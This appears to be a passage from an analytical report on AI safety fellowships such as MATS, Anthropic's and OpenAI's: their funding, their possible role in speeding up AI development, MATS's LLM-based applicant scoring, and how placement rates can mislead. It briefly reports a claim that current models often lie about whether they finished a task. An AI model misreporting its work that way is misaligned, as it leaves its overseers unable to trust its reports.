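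In another posting for the reinforcement learning track, Anthropic openly refers to "capabilities-focused projects" and says it supports those fellows directly, while Constellation supports the fellows in safety and security. All applicants still used one portal, but the company was working to separate them. That would help applicants who might otherwise assume from the program's history and name that every track leads to safety research. It would also make the program easier to assess, because Anthropic doesn't break down its count of 200 fellows by track.

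### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI started later and kept its fellows further from the company. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot for external researchers, engineers and practitioners, scheduled to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents, privacy and severe misuse. OpenAI is also interested in ethics and in applicants from the social sciences, which makes its program broader than Anthropic's mainly technical one.

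Fellows get OpenAI mentors, a monthly stipend and computing support, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI gives them credits for its API, the paid interface through which outside programmers use its models, but no access to its internal systems. It called the work "independent" research and, unlike Anthropic, did not ask for applicants interested in working at the company. It could still hire fellows, whom it would know well after nearly five months.

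Critics were more interested in what had happened inside OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. It disbanded two more teams with related tasks in October 2024 and February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The journalist Ronan Farrow pointed out that the fellowship announcement coincided with an investigation in which he reported on OpenAI's attitude to safety.

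The timing is weak evidence about the fellowship, since a company can plan a program months before announcing it. The more serious concern is whether temporary outsiders can replace permanent staff. A fellow with API credits can show that a released model has a fault, but an internal team can study a model before its release, see how developers trained it, and object if the company wants to release it despite problems. The fellowship is useful if OpenAI treats it as an addition to such teams, but even excellent papers from fellows would not make up for losing them.

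### Public money

Governments mostly employ people in this field and lend staff to the programs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mentor MATS fellows. The institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners, funds research projects rather than entry programs. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models and helps develop standards, but is not known to fund entry programs.

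Britain pays for doctoral training through UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research money. The agency funded a centre for safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College from 2019, and a newer one at York on the safety of autonomous systems. Students receive about four years of funding, and the universities choose the students and supervisors. This gives students more time and independence than a three-month fellowship. But the centres define AI safety broadly, including the reliability of robots and vehicles, so someone mainly concerned about losing control of advanced AI may not find a supervisor there.

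Even in Britain, much of the money for shorter programs comes from the United States. Besides the grant to ERA in Cambridge, Open Philanthropy recorded $1.6 million in 2025 for the London Initiative for Safe AI, which runs a shared office for researchers and programs. The British government benefits from these programs without paying for them. Berger wrote that former MATS fellows make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes.

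### Company recruitment and faster AI development

Some people in AI safety think company sponsorship does more harm than good, because it turns safety training into recruitment for AI companies, which speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Some steps in this argument have much more evidence behind them than others.

Safety and capabilities research need many of the same skills. Someone who can fine-tune a model, build a training environment and debug a failed experiment can use these skills for either purpose. Anthropic's reinforcement learning track, for example, requires one set of skills and offers both safety and capabilities projects.

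The argument then holds that AI companies will attract a large share of the people who have these skills. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, made this case against MATS in a public exchange with Kidd in late 2025. He said the employers who simply want machine learning researchers have the most money and offer some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs anywhere. A program that wants many applicants and good employment results will therefore tend to train people for those jobs, even if nobody intends it. Coefficient Giving also competes with AI companies when it hires its own staff, since some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at one.

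Running its own program makes it even easier for a company to recruit. Anthropic watches its fellows do research for four months and has hired over 35% of those from past cohorts. Recruitment is clearly one of the program's functions, but that alone is not a reason to object, because Anthropic says the people it hired joined to work on safety.

The critics therefore need to show that the recruits speed up AI development. Recruits would do this most directly by moving from safety to capabilities work. Three former MATS fellows have reported working on capabilities, a small number given that MATS had 446 alumni by late 2025, though others who made that move may be reluctant to tell MATS. Anthropic's newer tracks are stronger evidence for the critics, since a fellow there can work on capabilities from the first day. But some of these fellows are experienced engineers who might have joined an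 AI company anyway, and the program speeds up AI development only to the extent that it brings in people who would not have.

Safety researchers might also speed up AI without ever changing jobs. The reader who questioned Kairos about helping AI companies also worried about this, and thought it could make matters worse if the field's real shortage is in political work. The university group organiser defended how Kairos screens applicants and added that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so a program that accidentally trained one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still do good.

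The first reader replied with a thought experiment in which AI progress requires one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and high salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities. Companies would then be short of safety researchers. A program that trained one person of each kind would give companies one more safety researcher, which would let them use nine more capabilities researchers and speed up progress.

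The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the fixed ratio. A company short of safety staff can usually still train a stronger model. The ratio would hold if companies, or a regulator, kept models back until safety staff had dealt with their faults. In that case, additional researchers would bring the release forward, but they would also make the released model safer. The thought experiment shows that more safety researchers could mean faster progress, but not that this usually happens or that the result would be worse.

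Training environments raise the same problem in practice. Habryka expected most environments sold as safety work to simply make models more useful. He imagined, for example, one that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia, with the excuse that this reduces false statements. Another participant thought environments that really train models to lie less were worth building, because today's models lie so often about small things, such as whether they finished a task, that a monitor cannot raise an alarm every time. If they lied less, the remaining lies would stand out. The participant accepted that such work also makes AI companies look more competent than they are and may prevent minor accidents that would have served as warnings.

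For the argument to hold, the harm from faster development has to outweigh whatever the safety researchers achieve inside the companies. Habryka believes they achieve very little. He claimed that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, so the world would be no less safe if everyone doing applied safety work at the companies had never gone there. He added that these researchers had pressured many others to understate the risks. Another reader asked what data supported the comparison with Kimi K2. Without such data, the comparison is an informed person's impression, and the argument depends on it fairly heavily.

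Kidd agreed that it was bad for the world that AI companies were doubling or tripling in size every year, but he thought it would be worse if the number of safety researchers didn't keep up. He described the task as a race to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a safe AI system, because companies are more likely to adopt safety measures that cost less. He also wanted more people to work in advocacy and at non-profits that audit AI systems. He did not accept that Anthropic's safety work was worthless.

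He knew of only two companies selling training environments that had come out of the AI safety community, against about 150 organisations promoting safety. This count offers limited reassurance because organisations differ so much in size. Habryka's examples of founders from AI safety were those of Anthropic, OpenAI and, arguably, DeepMind, and any one of those companies has probably affected the speed of AI development more than most of the 150 put together.

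The other defence of company sponsorship, that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models, has considerable merit, but it is a better argument for safety jobs at AI companies than for the companies' fellowships. Coefficient Giving found in early 2025 that more capable models had made experimental safety research easier, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in strong systems. But OpenAI keeps its fellows out of its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces. Fellows get a large computing budget and a mentor who knows the internal systems, and a foundation could provide part of this. They would generally have to be hired to get access to unreleased models.

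## How applicants are scored and selected

Even with sponsors' funding, the large programs have far more applicants than places. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS mentors used to review the applications to their own streams. In 2026 a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, read every application first, and for most applicants a numerical score largely decided whether mentors saw their applications.

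### When each stream chose for itself

In the older process, applicants filled in a short general form and then dealt with each mentor separately. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, illustrates how much this varied. The applicant could choose among 40 mentors and answered written questions from 13 of them. Twelve mentors offered interviews, but only three of these were among the 13. Nine interviews took place in one week. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others only offered to answer the applicant's questions. Each mentor then sent MATS a ranking, and MATS made offers from the top down. The applicant spent 31 hours on the process and received five offers, but did something else instead.

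A mentor who reads applications personally can look for what a project needs. But two equally able applicants could face quite different tests, and reading applications takes up mentors' scarce time. MATS added a partial central review for winter 2026, though it still warned applicants in *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* that the process was "not standardized between streams".

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

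MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time in its Summer 2026 round. The figures below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which leaves out seven duplicate applications.

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | LLM |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | Mostly rubric scores from an LLM |
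| Got a test, interview or ranking | 519 | 23.6% | Mentors |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | Mentors' rankings and the number of places |

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research (experiments on AI models), theory or policy. The first LLM screen removed only the applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, about one in ten.

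The next stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants. An LLM scored each application against written rubrics, partly by sorting the skills and topics in the résumé into "familiar", "applied" and "expert". "Applied" required concrete use in a project or job, and "expert" required something like publications or leadership. Applicants with high enough scores could then apply to particular streams. The mentors read these applications, often set their own tests or interviews, and ranked the people they wanted.

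MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 ranked applicants and waitlisted the other 63, who could also serve as a comparison group for measuring the program's effect. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 40 of the 108 applicants who accepted went to the stream they had listed first.

MATS's summaries of the process put the number of applicants who reached the streams at about 600, rather than 804. The lower figure seems to cover only empirical applicants included in the score distribution. A third count, of everyone who applied to at least one stream, is 1,059.

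Some applicants advanced by routes other than the score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that MATS added 133 people because the LLM had recommended them for particular streams, and 14 for excellent results on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, selects fellows for his stream largely by his own work task. Among his trainees in the 2026 pool, mentors ranked eight of the 14 who had failed the central review and five of the nine who had passed, which is almost the same proportion.

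### The composite score

For the empirical track, MATS combined the rubric scores into one number, the composite score. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula (MATS numbers its cohorts, and 10.0 was summer 2026):

composite = 0.50 × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS

TE = 0.50 × MLE + 0.30 × SWE + 0.20 × Math

RS stands for research skills, TE for technical execution and SS for soft skills. Technical execution is an average of machine learning engineering (MLE), software engineering (SWE) and mathematics (Math). MATS multiplied the research skills score by a relevance factor before adding it in. The factor was 1.0 if the applicant's experience matched the streams directly, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant.

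Two invented applicants show how this works. Their scores run from 0 to 10, which is easier to follow than the real scale of 0 to 4.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| RS | 7, direct | 9, distant |
| MLE | 7 | 4 |
| SWE | 7 | 4 |
| Math | 5 | 10 |
| SS | 6 | 6 |

A's technical execution is 0.50 × 7 + 0.30 × 7 + 0.20 × 5 = 6.6. The composite is therefore 0.50 × 7 + 0.35 × 6.6 + 0.15 × 6 = 6.71.

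B is the better researcher and an outstanding mathematician, but has worked in a distant field. The multiplier cuts B's research skills score from 9 to 5.4. B's technical execution score is 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 10 = 5.2, and the composite score is 0.50 × 5.4 + 0.35 × 5.2 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.42. Without the multiplier, B would score 7.22 and rank above A.

B's perfect mark in mathematics adds little to the composite score. Mathematics makes up a fifth of technical execution, which makes up 35% of the total, so each point in mathematics adds 0.07, compared with 0.50 for a point in directly relevant research skills. MATS had a sensible reason to favour relevance, because a fellow has only about three months to produce something, but the formula puts people from other fields at a disadvantage.

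B could also have applied to the theory track, which had its own admissions process. Of the 687 people who chose it, many alongside other tracks, 229 reached the streams and 36 received offers. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that the policy and technical governance tracks used a different rubric, with analytical communication in place of technical execution.

### Three ways to measure a prediction

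A selection score is useful if it predicts something that the program cares about. Three statistics describe how well it does so.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether mentors ranked an applicant. It is the probability that a random ranked applicant has a higher score than a random unranked one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and scores that perfectly separated the two groups would give 1.

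Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of a group of people. It runs from −1 for opposite orders, through 0 for no relationship, to 1 for identical orders. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of people and D is the sum of the squared differences between each person's two ranks. Suppose four fellows come first, second, third and fourth on a coding test, and their mentors place them second, first, fourth and third. Each rank differs by one, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

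R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for. At an R² of 0.25, the predictions have 25% less squared error than a guess that everyone will perform at the average, so the typical error is only about 13% smaller.

### An analysis without a named author

Most of the public evidence on how well MATS's selection worked comes from MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses that someone with access to the program's internal records generated on 10 May to help plan the autumn round. The site lists no author, though parts are in the first person. Its technical notes cite a "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An AI agent therefore very probably did much of the analysis and perhaps wrote most of the text. At least one person was also involved. According to the notes, someone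 called Sanyu re-ran part of the scoring and spotted a fault in an application form.

The text and the tables sometimes disagree. According to the text, for example, applicants in the lowest three fifths by composite score "essentially never" reached the streams, but the table beneath gives their chances as 16%, 30% and 31%. The tables are more reliable, because the author seems to have made the mistakes when summarising them.

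The author warns that findings from a single cohort may not hold up, and that a few results will look interesting by chance because the analysis makes no general correction for the number of comparisons. The analysis also came too early to include any mentors' ratings of the summer 2026 fellows, so it can test whether the composite predicted whom mentors chose, but not whether it predicted who did good research.

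### Predicting whom mentors choose

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite has an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants. This is less impressive than it looks, because MATS had used the composite to decide which applicants the mentors would see, and mentors could hardly rank people whose applications they never received.

The composite's AUC of 0.82 mostly reflects MATS's own rule of sending the highest scorers to the streams. The streams considered 791 empirical applicants and ranked 147. If MATS had instead given every applicant a random number and sent the 791 highest to the streams, and the mentors had then chosen 147 without knowing the numbers, the random number would have had an AUC of 0.79. The real gate was less strict, because of the side routes and the other tracks, so the composite is more informative than this comparison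 suggests.

Among the 791 applicants whom the streams considered, the AUC is 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.72. This means that an applicant who made a ranking would have a higher composite score than one who did not about two times in three. This test is fairer, though it may slightly understate the composite's accuracy because most of the weakest applicants were already out of the pool.

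The weights hardly matter to this result. MATS chose them by judgement, and its *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with weights fitted to the mentors' choices. The fitted weights give mathematics 23% of the total instead of 7%, and machine learning engineering nothing. They raise the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, which is within the margin of error, and weighting all five scores equally does as well as MATS's formula. The weights matter much more for individual applicants. With the fitted weights, the invented applicants A and B would nearly tie, at about 6.5 and 6.3.

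The author also recommends using the composite more strictly, with a floor at about the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the streams, arguing that almost nobody below it gets ranked. The figures in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* do not support this. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A floor at the 40th percentile would have excluded about 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in that table, or a quarter. Some of them had probably come in by the side routes, so a floor with exceptions would exclude fewer, but MATS would be unwise to adopt a floor on this evidence.

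A single composite also compromises between streams that want different people. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* found that streams studying the inside of AI models strongly favoured mathematics and research skills, while streams working on AI control, which means keeping a model safe even if it works against its operators, leaned towards software engineering and soft skills. Individual streams seem to differ even more. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the rank correlation between the composite and a stream's own ranking runs from −0.60 to 0.88. However, many of these streams ranked only five to ten people, and about a third of random orderings of five people would give a correlation of at least 0.60, positive or negative.

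### Advice from the language model

The LLM also advised on whether each applicant suited each stream, and mentors saw this advice. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it recommended 91% of all applications and 98% of the applicants whom streams later ranked. Because it recommended nearly every application, it was unlikely to miss many of those ranked. A recommended application had a 3.0% chance of being ranked, compared with 2.8% for applications overall. The strength of the recommendation was more informative. Streams ranked 5.9% of strongly recommended applications, 2.1% of weakly recommended ones and 0.7% of those the LLM rejected. These differences may overstate how well the LLM judged applicants, since some mentors may have followed its advice.

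About half of the empirical applicants who reached the streams took a test of "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite did for the same people. Mentors ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. The test barely correlated with the composite (0.03), so it measured something else, and using both may work better than using either alone. Assessors judged that 24 people had misused AI tools. On average, they scored as well as those with the top grade, and mentors ranked three of them. MATS lets an LLM read applications, but its *Frequently asked questions* tells applicants not to use one to write any part of them without explicit permission.

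### Predicting who does well

Mentors might rank the wrong applicants highly, so fellows' performance during the program is a better test of selection. In earlier MATS cohorts, mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and the average of the four served as an overall rating out of 10.

In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted admission in three successive cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but their correlation with mentors' later ratings was around zero or slightly negative. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicted the ratings somewhat better, with an R² of 0.08 to 0.34, by combining test results, education, experience and, for two of the cohorts, reviewers' scores. The table also includes average ratings from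 MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | CodeSignal and admission (AUC) | CodeSignal and ratings (rank correlation) | All features and ratings (R²) | Average rating | Ratings of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | – | – | – | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 0.34 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.26 | 7.52 | 40% |

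The R² figures are probably higher than the same method would achieve on a new cohort. A regression with many predictors and few people will fit some of the noise. The winter 2026 analysis lists nine features for only 55 fellows, and nine columns of random numbers would give an R² of about 0.17 on average. The five features for winter 2024–25 did no better than random numbers would have. Only the summer 2025 figure is well above what chance would produce.

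Some evidence suggests that people judged applications better than the LLM did, at least in a simple version of its task. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* applied the LLM's sorting of skills to two earlier cohorts. The number of skills at each of the three levels had an R² of about 0.05 with mentors' ratings, barely above chance, while reviewers' scores from the earlier central process had an R² of 0.16 to 0.18. The author notes that the comparison is unfair to the 2026 method because nobody re-ran the full rubric on the old applications. MATS could still do that, which would be a useful check on a system that now rejects more than a thousand people a round.

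The composite has been tested once against an outside measure of skill. Anthropic and OpenAI, which shared a stream in 2026, designed a five-hour research engineering task for its applicants independently of MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between composite and task scores among the 87 applicants who completed the task. The confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26, which rules out a strong relationship within this group but not a moderate one.

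### Range restriction

All these comparisons have a weakness that statisticians call range restriction. Mentors rate only the fellows whom MATS admits, and the 87 people who took the engineering task had already passed several stages. If everyone in a group has done well on a test, their scores differ only slightly and those differences may predict little, even if the test was excellent at screening out weak applicants.

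Selection on several qualities at once makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 25 applicants, one for every combination of coding and research judgement on a scale of 1 to 5, and performance is the sum of the two scores. Coding and judgement are uncorrelated, and the correlation between coding and performance is 0.71. If the program admits only the six applicants whose total is at least 8, the correlation between coding and performance among them drops to 0.5, although coding contributes as much to performance as before. Coding and judgement have a correlation of −0.5 among those admitted, because anyone who scored 3 on one needed a 5 on the other to get in.

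Something like this may have happened at MATS. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher CodeSignal scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. This is probably because MATS admitted some strong programmers with limited interest in AI safety and some committed people with modest programming skills. It seems less likely that learning to code makes people care less about the subject. The same trade-off would weaken the correlation between coding scores and overall ratings, making the coding test look less useful than it is.

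The limited range of scores among fellows probably does not explain everything. Plenty of fellows got in with middling CodeSignal scores, so the range was not extremely narrow, and a test that strongly predicted research performance should have shown some positive correlation with it among the 198 fellows in the three cohorts. A reasonable reading is that the coding test helps to identify people who cannot program well enough, but is a poor way to choose among those who can. The author's advice to drop CodeSignal or give it less weight therefore makes more sense for choosing among capable programmers than for screening out weak ones.

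Medical schools and hospitals have the same difficulty. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared application data with interns' later performance at five emergency medicine residencies and found that the factors used in selection did not correlate with performance. They too could only assess people the programs had accepted.

### How good are the mentors' ratings?

A predictor can't work well if the outcome is badly measured. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in their scores. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two of the four. The author attributes this overlap to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high marks for everything.

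Such high correlations suggest that mentors are largely recording one overall impression of each fellow. Some fellows may be good at everything, but admission involves trade-offs between qualities, which should make those qualities less closely related among fellows than among applicants. The overall impression may still be accurate, but it hardly agrees with other measures. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the rank correlation between mentors' ratings and the grades on fellows' research plans is 0.23 for winter 2024–25, 0.11 for summer 2025 and 0.06 for winter 2026. The plan grades did not predict later publications either.

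For the same reason, the average ratings are weak evidence of whether selection has improved. They stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 through four cohorts, and the author concludes that applicant quality sets the limit and that a better selection process would change little. But each cohort had a different group of mentors, and a mentor who sees stronger fellows every year may come to expect more from them, so average ratings could stay at 7 while the fellows got much better. Winter 2026, the first cohort with some central review, had the highest average and the largest share of ratings of 8 or more. This is only a hint that central review helped, because MATS had to calculate the overall rating differently for that cohort.

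### Later rounds

MATS kept the central stage but changed the tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the autumn 2026 round as experienced by a mathematics and computer science graduate with no AI safety work on their résumé. The applicant took a research-taste test and a coding test, each about an hour and a half long. The coding test involved writing evaluations of an LLM's output, and the applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom. Eight of nine streams rejected the applicant. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview, which the applicant thought they had reached mainly because of an essay. The whole process took 35 to 40 hours, compared with the 31 hours the 2024 applicant recorded, so for this applicant at least, central review saved no time.

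For winter 2027, MATS told applicants to expect the coding assessment alone to take three to five hours. It contacts references only after the first stage and makes final offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants' rankings.

The new tests may predict research performance better than CodeSignal did, but MATS will run into range restriction again if it evaluates them only on the fellows it admits. It could get much better evidence by also sending the streams a small random sample of applicants who scored below the cutoff, without telling mentors which ones they were. If mentors ranked these applicants nearly as often as the others, the cutoff would be too high or the score too inaccurate. To learn whether the score predicts research performance and not only mentors' choices, MATS would also have to admit some of the applicants from below the cutoff.

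## What placement rates measure

A program's placement rate is the share of its former fellows whom it counts as working in AI safety. Applicants and donors mostly see this rate, and people outside the program rarely see its mentors' ratings or test scores. To calculate the rate, the program has to decide which former fellows to include, what work counts, when to check, and how to treat people who don't reply.

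These decisions can change the rate a lot. Suppose a program admits 100 people and 90 finish. A year later, 45 of them work for AI safety organisations, 15 do independent safety research and 30 do something else, although six of those 30 held a safety job for a few months first. The program surveys all 90 and gets 50 replies. These come from 35 of the people employed in AI safety, 10 of the independent researchers and five of the rest, including two of the six who had held a safety job. Each row of the table keeps the decisions from the rows above and adds one.

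| How the program counts | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts people who now work for a safety organisation, out of everyone admitted | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Leaves out people who did not finish | 45 of 90 | 50% |
| Also counts independent researchers | 60 of 90 | 67% |
| Also counts anyone who has held a safety job since the program | 66 of 90 | 73% |
| Considers only people who answered the survey | 47 of 50 | 94% |

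The program could truthfully publish any of these figures, but someone who read only that 94% of alumni had gone into AI safety probably wouldn't guess that fewer than half of the people admitted had a job in the field a year later.

### What counts as AI safety work

The best-documented published rate comes from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid-2024. The survey covered alumni of the first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS added the two groups and reported 78%.

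Whether the rate is 49% or 78% depends on whether independent research counts as a placement. Some independent researchers choose to work that way and do it well, while others do it as they look for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful. A donor who wants more research might reasonably count both groups, but the 49% figure is more relevant to an applicant who wants to know the chances of getting a salaried job, although it also includes interns.

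Placement rates also depend on whether part-time work counts. About five months after its spring 2024 extension phase, MATS found that 61% of the fellows were working on AI safety full time and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Counting both groups raises the placement rate from 61% to 83%. This was also a favourable group to measure, because MATS had selected these fellows from a larger cohort to continue.

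Work at AI companies is harder to classify. The three former fellows who told MATS they worked on capabilities chose that category themselves. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was on the company's pretraining team. (Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of making a language model.) The third was working on startups intended to improve AI safety, which many people would count as safety work. If MATS had sorted people by employer and treated Anthropic as a safety organisation, it could have counted all three as placements. The 1.4% that MATS reported for capabilities work includes only one of them, because the other two answered after MATS had calculated the figure.

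The 2024 report also gives a second figure of 78%, which is easy to confuse with the share in alignment work. When MATS asked about publications, 78% said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Presumably only the 68% of respondents who had published could answer. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. This second figure reflects opinions about MATS's influence on particular pieces of writing, and it combines people who thought MATS was probably necessary with people who thought it only possibly was. Neither figure measures the share of fellows who work in AI safety because of MATS.

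### The people who did not answer

The 72 respondents to the MATS survey were 46% of the alumni it covered, so there were about 157 alumni in all. The figure of 78% in alignment work comes from the same survey, so we can calculate how much the missing answers could change it.

About 56 of the 72 respondents were in alignment work. If none of the 85 or so other alumni were, the true rate would be 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them were, it would be 141 out of 157, or 90%. In general, if a share r of people answer and a share p of those work in the field, the limits are:

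lowest possible rate = r × p

highest possible rate = r × p + (1 − r)

With r = 0.46 and p = 0.78, the limits are 36% and 90%. The gap between them is 1 − r, here 54 percentage points, regardless of how respondents answered. If 90% of MATS alumni had responded, the gap would have been 10 points. For people with a job or internship in alignment or control, the limits are 23% and 77%.

The true rate is unlikely to be close to either limit. If half of the people who didn't answer were in alignment work, it would be 63%. It would be 78% only if they were in the field as often as the people who did answer. They may not have been, because someone who has left AI safety has less reason to fill in a survey about it and may no longer read the emails. But at least one disappointed respondent did reply, writing that MATS had been a slightly negative experience and had made them feel out of place in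 the AI safety community. Former fellows with demanding research jobs may also ignore surveys. The true rate was probably below 78%, but the survey can't show by how much. MATS (2026) acknowledges that a later survey, from 2025, drew mostly engaged and successful alumni.

The missing answers also make the cost of each placement uncertain. Kidd put the cost of one additional fellow at $40,800. That is about $52,000 for each fellow who ends up in the field if the placement rate is 78%, and about $113,000 if it is 36%. The calculation is rough because it applies a 2025 cost to much earlier cohorts, but a donor comparing MATS with another program would want to know which figure was closer.

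### Looking people up

A program can avoid most of this problem by looking up its former participants instead of asking them. In 2026, Kairos had an AI agent go through all its program records to find people who now worked full time in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand and kept only those at organisations that Kairos considered committed to the mission, which it called a relatively high bar. They found around 80 people.

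Kairos described this as a conservative estimate, and it probably is, because the manual check would catch people the agent had wrongly included but not people it had missed. The bar still depends on Kairos's opinion of each employer, so another organisation could apply the same method and get a different number.

Kairos also did not publish how many people it searched for, so its count of 80 people can't be converted into a rate. SPAR alone has more than 400 fellows in a round, so the rate is probably low. A low rate would be less damning than it sounds, because many people do SPAR part time alongside other commitments, and those from recent rounds have had little time to find a job. A program with a low rate can also be good value if it costs little per person. To judge that, a donor would need to know how much Kairos spent to reach the 80.

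ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps in AI safety and pays participants' costs, has published more of this information. In 2026 it published an impact assessment that it had written for a funding application. ML4Good reported its survey's response rate, tried to estimate outcomes for people who hadn't answered, and gave a full cost per outcome. It chose which outcomes to measure before it surveyed its alumni, but after the bootcamps took place.

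An eight-day bootcamp is often one step among several, so even with better surveys, more than one program can count the same job as a placement. Among more than 600 current and former fellows of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal Research, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. Someone might attend ML4Good, join SPAR, spend three months at MATS and then get a job that all three programs could count. Each program's rate would be correct, but a funder who added up the placements would think three people had entered the field.

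### How figures age

Placement rates also change as programs grow, and old figures can stay in circulation. Anthropic told applicants for fellowships starting in May and July 2026 that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. A later version of the text, which the University of Chicago posted for its graduate students, attributes the same 80% figure to "one of our earlier cohorts". When Anthropic invited applications for its next January cohort, due by 18 October 2026, it said that the program had had more than 200 participants, and that over 65% had published work from their fellowship and over 35% had joined the company.

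The figures that suggest a drop in both rates do not measure quite the same things. Fellows can turn down an offer. If 40% receive one and an eighth of those decline, 35% join, so Anthropic may have been making offers as often as before.

The fall in publications may also be smaller than it seems. "Produced papers" could include papers that were not yet public, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. If, for example, 130 of 200 fellows have published and 40 of the others are still in the program or have just left, the rate is 65% overall but 81% among the 160 who have had time to finish. But Anthropic's program expanded quickly, and its newer fellows may simply have published less. Comparing cohorts at the same number of months after the fellowship would settle the question.

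MATS's advertised rate has a different timing problem, because it may count fellows whom MATS was still funding. When it recruited for summer 2026, MATS announced that about 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", without giving a survey date, response rate or definition. It also reported that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS funds. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, so around 74 of them, or about a sixth of the 446 fellows MATS had trained, were probably in the extension at the time. They were doing real research, but nobody else had hired them yet. MATS later put a placement rate of 75% on its front page, which may reflect a stricter definition, a different group of alumni or a real decline.

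In the same announcement, MATS reported that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. If that refers to all 446 alumni, it would be about 45 people but possibly fewer organisations, because several alumni may have founded the same one. The figure also doesn't show how many of these organisations are still active or what they have achieved.

A placement rate counts a summer intern the same as the founder of a large research group. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for programs like ML4Good's guessed that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If that's roughly right, a program could raise its placement rate by admitting candidates who are more likely to find positions and still do less good.

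### Figures for applicants and donors

Other programs publish high rates with much less explanation. LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". This wording covers anyone who has worked in the field since the program, so a former fellow who leaves after six months still counts. A rate that counted only alumni now working in the field would exclude that person.

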